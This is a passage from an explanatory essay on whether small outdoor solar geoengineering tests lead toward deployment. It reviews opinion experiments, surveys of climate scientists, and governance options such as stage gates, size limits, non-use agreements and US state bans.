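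Weakly held opinions are easier to change, so these figures are poor forecasts, but this is also a reason to take normalization seriously. Measuring normalization requires an experiment, because a survey alone can mislead. For example, *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* (2023) reports that people in Singapore and the United States who encountered more climate information were more supportive, but existing worry about the climate may lead people both to read more about it and to support geoengineering.

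### Does news of a test change people's minds?

The most direct experiment so far used reports modeled on two real balloon releases. In April and May 2023, Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Like diamonds in the sky?*, recruited 3,013 people in Mexico, Britain and the United States and randomly gave each of them one of nine texts. One text contained only background on stratospheric injection. The other eight resembled newspaper articles and varied three details:

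- the release took place in Mexico or Britain;
- a university or a start-up carried it out;
- it was a small research test with one balloon, or a large release of hundreds of balloons with commercial aims.

Everyone then rated their support for developing and deploying the technology on a five-point scale. The average was 3.13, just above neutral, and the nine groups did not differ significantly. If the texts had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Reading about a university instead of a start-up raised support by roughly 0.09 points, but the size and purpose of the release made no detectable difference.

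This is evidence against a large normalization effect, though a smaller one could have escaped notice. If the nine groups were about equal in size, roughly 335 people read only the background and 1,340 read about a small test. The standard deviation of the answers was 1.21 points, so the standard error of the difference between these two sets of people would be

1.21 × √(1/335 + 1/1,340) ≈ 0.07 points

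A comparison of this size would usually detect a rise of 0.2 points, equivalent to one person in five moving up a step on the scale. It would often miss a rise of 0.1 points, but one person in ten becoming more favorable could decide a close vote.

One result suggested an effect in the opposite direction. People who read about a small university test in Britain rated an international ban or moratorium as more important than those who read only the background, by 2.78 to 2.51 on a four-point scale. Reading about the same test set in Mexico had no such effect, and Baum and colleagues could not explain the difference. Because the study used nine texts and asked several questions, the result may well be due to chance.

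Earlier experiments also give little reason to expect information alone to build support. Baum and colleagues reviewed around ten of them and concluded that people generally become more negative as they learn more about stratospheric injection, unless the description ties it closely to natural processes or presents it as a solution to climate change. *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* (2022) reports an American experiment in which negative messages influenced support for a research program more than positive ones did. News of a real test would probably contain both kinds of message, since opponents would comment on it too.

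*Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2025) reports an American experiment in which the political party behind a message influenced people's views of solar geoengineering more than the message's description of the technology did. A test that one party championed might therefore make deployment more acceptable to its own voters and less acceptable to everyone else. The national average might change little, so an experiment that reports only averages would miss the effect.

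Reactions on social media suggest that announcing an experiment can upset people more than it reassures them. *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering* (2023) analyzes 814,924 English-language tweets from 2009 to 2021 that used the hashtag #geoengineering. Negative and neutral emotions increased after announcements of projects and experiments, while positive emotions increased after governance events. But people who use the hashtag are not typical of the public, and many of them believe that aircraft are already spraying poison. The tone may also have changed because the angriest users were the most likely to tweet after an announcement, rather than because anyone changed their mind.

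### An experiment that could settle more

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a successful test. In the newspaper-style experiment, people read that someone had released material, but the experiment didn't compare people who read that the release had worked with an otherwise identical group who read that it had failed or never happened. A better experiment would randomly give people one of five reports about the same proposed 1-kilogram release.

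| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| A | A description of the proposal only |
| B | Regulators refused permission |
| C | The test went ahead, with no results yet |
| D | The test went ahead safely and the particles behaved as hoped |
| E | The test went ahead safely but the particles clumped together |

Comparing C with A would measure the combined effect of permission and the release itself. Comparing D with C would measure what success adds, and E would show whether a disappointing result reduces support. B is necessary because refusal might also change opinions, and a regulator must choose between permission and refusal. A sixth group could read that a laboratory had produced the same good result as in D. If support rose just as much in that group, the increase would come from the knowledge gained, with no added effect from releasing material outdoors.

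Researchers should ask each group separate questions about repeating the test, running a larger test and deploying the technology, then ask again several months later. A rise in support that disappears within a week would do little to help the next project. They should also record who strongly opposes the technology, because a test could raise average support while making opponents more determined.

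Such an experiment would need many participants. If 47% of people support deployment and a successful test raises this to 50%, researchers would need about 4,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The five groups would total nearly 22,000 people, fewer than Baum and colleagues surveyed in their 30 countries.

An invented news story is also a weak substitute for months of real coverage. ARIA's fog experiment, planned for the winter of 2027, may allow a better study. Researchers could survey the same people before and after the experiment, and randomly choose some of them to receive real news reports about the results. They would still learn only about public opinion, which a government may ignore.

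### What climate scientists expect and want

The closest recent evidence on Jamieson's fear of a research lobby is a New Scientist survey, which Dinneen and Cuff (2025) reported in *Climate scientists expect attempts to dim the sun by 2100*. The magazine contacted nearly 800 people who had contributed to the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and 120 replied.

SRM360's *Climate Scientists Expect SRM Deployment Attempt This Century* (2025) gives more detailed results. Two thirds of the scientists expected a country or private group to attempt large-scale sunlight reflection this century, and 9% did not. But only 21% agreed that the world should consider deployment if warming were certain to pass 2 °C, while 64% disagreed. Four in five wanted a new treaty to govern any deployment. As a group, the scientists expected deployment but did not want it, whereas a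 lobby would push for it.

Almost half of the scientists supported small outdoor experiments, so the gap between support for tests and support for deployment was more than twice as wide as among the public. The true gap may be even wider, because the question about deployment described a world already certain to miss its climate target. Scientists, at least, seem able to support a test without supporting the deployment that critics fear will follow.

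However, one in three told New Scientist that slow progress on emission cuts had made them more supportive of research. They did not cite the success of any test, but the question, as SRM360 describes it, mentioned emissions and gave them no chance to name tests as a cause. Scientific American's *As Earth's Climate Unravels, More Scientists Are Ready to Test Geoengineering* describes a similar change, contrasting the growing support for experiments with the resistance its reporter met in interviews and at conferences ten years earlier.

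Only 15% of those invited replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. One in ten respondents said they had avoided geoengineering research to protect their reputation, so the field may attract people who are unusually sympathetic to it. More importantly, most contributors to a climate assessment do not work on geoengineering and have nothing to gain from it. To test Jamieson's prediction, researchers would have to survey people when they join a geoengineering project and again a few years later, alongside applicants who narrowly missed out on the same funding. If support for deployment grew much more in the funded group, that would be good evidence that doing the research increases support.

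## Rules meant to keep one test from leading to the next

Most of the rules proposed for geoengineering could stop a research team from moving to larger tests without good reason, but they would not stop other teams and governments from following its lead.

### Stage gates

A stage gate requires a project to get new approval before it can expand. It works only if the reviewers set their conditions before the results come in and control something the project needs, such as money or a permit.

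The World Health Organization published a model of this kind in 2014 and revised it in 2021, for genetically modified mosquitoes that might reduce malaria or dengue. Researchers start in the laboratory, move to large cages or isolated sites, and then release mosquitoes in open trials of increasing size. Monitoring continues if a country adopts the method. Regulators and ethics committees make a new decision before each phase.

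This model suits mosquito trials better than tests of stratospheric particles, because researchers can measure whether malaria falls in a few villages but can't learn from a planeload of sulfur dioxide how deployment would affect rainfall. The model is also harder to apply to gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, because even a small release might spread widely.

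In Burkina Faso, a research group called Target Malaria followed a step-by-step plan like this. With official approval, it released several thousand sterile modified male mosquitoes in 2019 and a different strain in August 2025. Days after the second release, the military government shut the project down before it reached a large test. The project's reviewers had approved both releases, so the decision to stop was political and did not come from the review process.

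Companies have used stage gates since the 1980s. Robert Cooper, the management researcher who popularized them, later complained that many were ineffective because managers seldom canceled a product once development had begun.

Reviewers have made very few decisions about geoengineering projects. The leaders of SPICE canceled their test before the panel had finished. Talati, a former member of the SCoPEx advisory committee, writes that the committee's recommendations and Saami opposition helped end the Swedish flight. According to UC Santa Cruz, Sikina Jinnah, a professor there who co-chaired the committee, and some other members wanted more public engagement before they could recommend the experiment itself. So reviewers have held back a project that many scientists thought promising, though not because of a disappointing result.

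The most important decision here is whether to allow a larger test after smaller ones. ARIA's reviewers faced it when they considered the Arctic ice project, which they recommended with changes. One approval is very weak evidence, because a committee that refused half of all such requests would still have an even chance of approving the first.

Stage gates address the first half of the slippery-slope claim, that a test makes the same team's next step easier. They don't restrain a rival who reads the published results, and ARIA's committee oversees only the research ARIA pays for. A gate can also fail if the reviewers share the team's enthusiasm or the sponsor relaxes the conditions. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended "exit ramps", meaning criteria for ending a line of research. Sponsors could strengthen these exit ramps by letting funding expire at each gate, so a project ends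 unless someone renews it.

### A second team to find the faults

Keith has proposed splitting research between a "blue team", which would design the best deployment it could, and a "red team", which would look for ways the design might fail. This responds to Jamieson's fear of a research lobby, because some experts would build their careers on finding problems.

No geoengineering program is known to have tried it, but the United States did something similar with nuclear waste. The Energy Department studied Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as a permanent storage site, and in 1987 Congress created an independent board to review the work. In January 2002 the board rated the technical basis for the department's estimates of how the site would perform as weak to moderate. President George W. Bush approved the site the next month. The project stalled years later, mainly because of opposition from Nevada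 and a change of president.

The board criticized the project independently and publicly but had no power to stop it. A red team could also make deployment more likely, because the blue team would fix the faults that the red team found. That would be a good outcome unless the repairs hid a deeper problem. Like stage gates, a red team mainly restrains the program that pays for it, though its published warnings might also discourage others.

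### Limits on size

In 2009 the Royal Society recommended a minimum size below which experiments would need no special regulation. It helped set up an initiative to discuss the idea, but the participants could not agree on what the minimum should be, or whether to have one, according to *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*.

Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, suggested actual numbers. They measured the size of a test by how much it would reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs, averaged over the whole planet and a full year. For example, suppose a test brightened clouds over an area of 10 by 10 km for ten days, reflecting an extra 50 watts per square meter there. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square km, so the average would be

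50 × (100 ÷ 510,000,000) × (10 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.0000003 watts per square meter

This test would fall below their lower limit of about a millionth of a watt per square meter. Research under that limit could go ahead if the team announced its plans in a public registry, disclosed its results and followed common safety rules wherever it worked. Above the upper limit, a hundredth of a watt per square meter, scientists would promise not to run experiments, and governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them.

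Keith later estimated that 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year would reflect about 0.5 watts per square meter, which gives a rough idea of where stratospheric tests would fall.

| Sulfur dioxide released in a year | Compared with the limits | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 1/4,000 of the lower limit | Allowed |
| 10 tonnes | 2.5 times the lower limit | None proposed |
| 25,000 tonnes | About 60% of the upper limit | None proposed |
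| 250,000 tonnes | About six times the upper limit | Moratorium |

Both releases that Reflective wants to study therefore fall in the gap where Parson and Keith proposed no rule. They left the gap partly because they expected tests of that size to add little scientific value, but thirteen years later a leading research plan depends on such tests.

The upper limit would at least keep the effect on the climate small. Parson and Keith described it as a level at which the global response might be barely detectable. But it corresponds to about 40,000 tonnes of sulfur dioxide and 0.004 °C of cooling. By the simple calculation used earlier for temperature tests, that cooling would take about 5,000 years to measure.

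A common objection is that limits get raised over time. The best-known limit on embryo research supports this, although it held easily for decades. In 1984 a British committee proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The limit held partly because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came close. The main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its blanket prohibition on growing embryos past 14 days in 2021, and three years later Britain's fertility regulator proposed a limit of 28 days. Pressure on the limit grew once scientists had something to gain by exceeding it, so if a size limit on geoengineering tests holds while nobody wants to exceed it, that doesn't show it will hold once somebody does.

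Hamilton (2013) objected in *Geoengineering: Governance Before Research Please* that even if every project stayed below the lower limit, a handful of them together could create a constituency that is hard to stop. A cap on total releases would not solve this, because ten one-kilogram tests could employ a hundred people and still use only 10 kilograms of material. Lin instead suggests a continuing assessment of the whole research program, which could detect growing budgets and lobbying as well as growing releases.

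A registry is much easier to introduce than a cap, but the US registry for weather modification works badly. Operators have had to report their activities to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) since the 1970s. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) cites a government audit estimating that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. NOAA had not designed its forms for solar geoengineering, and it has no power to refuse an activity.

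Size limits mostly restrain teams that already accept them. The promises that apply above the upper limit could also restrain rival governments, but only if those governments made them.

### The 2010 biodiversity decision

In 2008, the parties to the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to hold off on ocean fertilization until the science was adequate. In 2010, they extended this request to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. They made an exception for small scientific studies in a "controlled setting", if the studies were needed to gather specific data and followed a thorough assessment of their environmental effects.

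Parson and Keith described the decision as opposing all geoengineering research, which overlooks this exception. The decision, like the 2008 request, is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. The parties reaffirmed the decision in 2016 and 2024.

Unlike the 2008 version, the exception does not confine research to coastal waters, but its wording is vague. A "controlled setting" could mean a laboratory or a carefully monitored area of the atmosphere. The parties gave no figure for "small" and did not say whether a successful small study could justify a slightly larger one.

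The decision applies to every government's projects, so it covers both halves of the claim, but its record is weak. The unauthorized iron release off Canada, which is a party, came less than two years later. Britain and Australia, also parties, have since paid for outdoor tests of sunlight reflection, which they could defend as small studies. The decision has probably made such tests harder to defend in public, but no government is known to have abandoned one solely because of it.

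### The proposed non-use agreement

The academics whose 2022 letter Clark criticized want to go much further, with an international non-use agreement. Governments would stop public funding for developing solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments on their territory and refuse patents. They would also promise not to deploy the technology, even if others developed it, and oppose making it a policy option in international bodies. The agreement would not prohibit climate research as such. More than 500 academics have signed the letter, and African environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023, but governments have not negotiated a treaty.

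A non-use agreement is the most complete answer to the slippery-slope argument because it targets the next test, the commercial interest behind it and deployment itself. Refusing patents would make a company like Stardust less attractive to investors, which neither a stage gate nor a size limit would do. But an agreement without the United States and China would leave out the two countries best able to deploy alone. Even if both joined, a later government could withdraw when summers got worse, and it would have fewer independent studies to consult.

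Jinnah has co-written a paper arguing against a broad non-use agreement, according to UC Santa Cruz. Part of the dispute is whether a government that promises not to deploy geoengineering should also promise not to allow small tests. If it allowed them, the tests could reveal reasons not to deploy, but opponents would have to trust the government to keep its promise even if the tests went well.

### State bans in the United States

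Tennessee adopted the first state ban in April 2024. It prohibits releasing substances into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight" (SRM360, 2025). Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. In Florida, offenders can face five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, and publicly owned airports must file monthly reports, according to the Florida Senate.

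Hester and Segall, who oppose blanket bans, count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which is also critical of bans, counts 70 bills in 29 states in the 2026 session, only one of which became law. That one was probably Louisiana's *SB189* (2026), which took effect on August 1 without the governor's signature. It prohibits releasing chemicals by burning fuel with the express purpose of affecting temperature. Three states therefore have bans in late 2026, including Louisiana, which already had one before SB189 added to it.

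The laws target purpose instead of size, so a company selling cooling credits clearly breaks them, no matter how little it releases. But a university team could say that its kilogram of particles was meant to show how particles grow, not to cool anything. Nobody knows whether a court would agree. Parson and Keith warned in 2013 that rules based on purpose would give researchers a reason to hide their purpose.

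Florida has documented no violations, and Hester and Segall say that nobody had been doing what the law prohibits. The ban may discourage future applicants, but it has not yet stopped a known test. State bans also apply only within the state's borders. A team can launch from another state, and particles in the stratosphere will still cross Florida.

Hester and Segall propose permits instead. Their model bill for Texas would require a public hearing, at least 60 days' notice and limits on the material released. Regulators would have to find that the risks of a release were substantially smaller than the risks of refusing it. That comes close to requiring them to judge what difference the test would make, but the bill does not require them to consider whether one permit would lead to requests for larger releases. Releases below a size that regulators choose would need no permit.

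An Alaskan borough has already adopted a permit law. Last summer the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker surprised residents of Homer, on the Kenai Peninsula, with tests nearby. On October 20 the borough's assembly required anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get permission or face a fine. The law makes further tests harder, at least on paper, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), also by Segall, presents it as a model for others.

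### Whether bans push work into hiding

MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) argues that heavy regulation would discourage responsible researchers while bad actors continued "in the shadows". The best direct evidence for this is Make Sunsets' move from Mexico to the United States. But the company moved openly, and no team is known to have gone into hiding because of a state ban.

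The evidence is stronger that public opposition makes researchers less open. After the Swedish flight was called off, one of the lead SCoPEx investigators said that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Louise Bedsworth, who served on the project's advisory committee, quotes this in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* as a reason to set clear rules. Talati also reports that some scientists are considering being less transparent. A ban might also make researchers less open, but so might any rule that gives opponents advance notice.

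The ban on biological weapons is a more alarming precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspections, and laboratories are easy to hide. Satellites could detect a stratospheric deployment, so governments could check a ban on deployment far more easily than a ban on one-kilogram tests. Most current proposals would nonetheless restrict tests first.

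A ban on tests can lower the chance of deployment even if it drives some tests into secrecy. If a ban stops nine tests in ten and the tenth goes ahead in secret, it raises the chance of deployment only when the secret test adds more than ten times as much to that chance as an open one would. If the ban stops only half of the tests and the rest go ahead in secret, each secret test needs to add just over twice as much. A secret test could plausibly add that much when the teams that obey the ban are universities willing to publish unfavorable results and the teams that don't are companies with a product to sell.

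### Do harmless tests need rules of their own?

In *Comment on the Proposed Governance Framework*, a letter to the SCoPEx committee, Parson (2020) argued that a single experiment with almost no environmental effect was the wrong place to settle the future of geoengineering. He took the fear of a slide toward deployment seriously, but thought the team could not address it by changing the experiment, so a separate public body should lead the wider discussion. He warned that if the committee made SCoPEx resolve every concern about the field, later teams with less money and time might have to do the same, and valuable research could stop.

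*Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* had similarly argued that the SCoPEx balloon would be prohibitively expensive to scale up for deployment, so the experiment would not bring deployment hardware closer. A team can make it a rule to use such equipment, but the rule affects only the cost of the next step.

The opposing view is that giving permission for a test matters even if the material used in it is insignificant. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* describes the SPICE test, which would have had no effect on the climate, as a symbolic step toward outdoor experiments.

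Jinnah and her fellow committee members concluded in Science in 2024, after SCoPEx had ended, that small outdoor experiments need governance but that a new committee for each one is a poor way to provide it. According to UC Santa Cruz, they want a public body with enforcement powers to lead this governance, with advice from a range of interested groups and an international component. Universities and funders would enforce common standards, and private projects would face rigorous scientific review.

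Despite their different starting points, Parson and Jinnah both want the broad questions settled by a body above the level of a single project. They differ over what to do until such a body exists. Parson acknowledged in 2020 that none did, and Talati said the same five years later. If a test is treated as ordinary science in the meantime, nobody examines the precedent it sets. But a regulator can limit that precedent through the wording of the permit, without holding a national debate.

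Talati (2024), in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, rejects both the claim that existing oversight is enough and the claim that good governance is impossible. The committee produced guidance on law, finances, safety, science and public engagement that later projects can reuse. Reusing it should make review quicker and could also make approval easier to get. Critics would see easier approval as a drawback, though most researchers would consider it the purpose of the guidance.

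### What official advisers recommend

Official advisers have mostly recommended a moratorium on deployment and large experiments, while leaving some room for small experiments. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, called for this in 2023. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* notes that the commission also wanted research to be transparent and not led by for-profit institutions. Gupta (2025) reports similar advice from the European Commission's scientific advisers, who would allow small outdoor experiments only if they met broad oversight criteria.

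The Overshoot Commission applied the word "large" to experiments that risk significant harm across borders. Reflective's 25,000-tonne release would spread through a whole hemisphere, but it might not count as large if its effects were as slight as expected. A moratorium defined by physical harm could therefore permit the experiment that comes closest to deployment.

The White House published a research plan and governance principles in 2023, but Hester and Segall point out that the documents created no enforceable obligations. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) released an independent expert review the same year. The reviewers found that too little was known to justify deployment, and recommended an international scientific assessment and work on rules for both experiments and deployment.

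Jinnah and her coauthors think UNEP's governing body, the United Nations Environment Assembly, could lead international research governance. In early 2024 Switzerland asked the assembly to set up an expert group on the subject. Governments could not agree on what the group should do, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.
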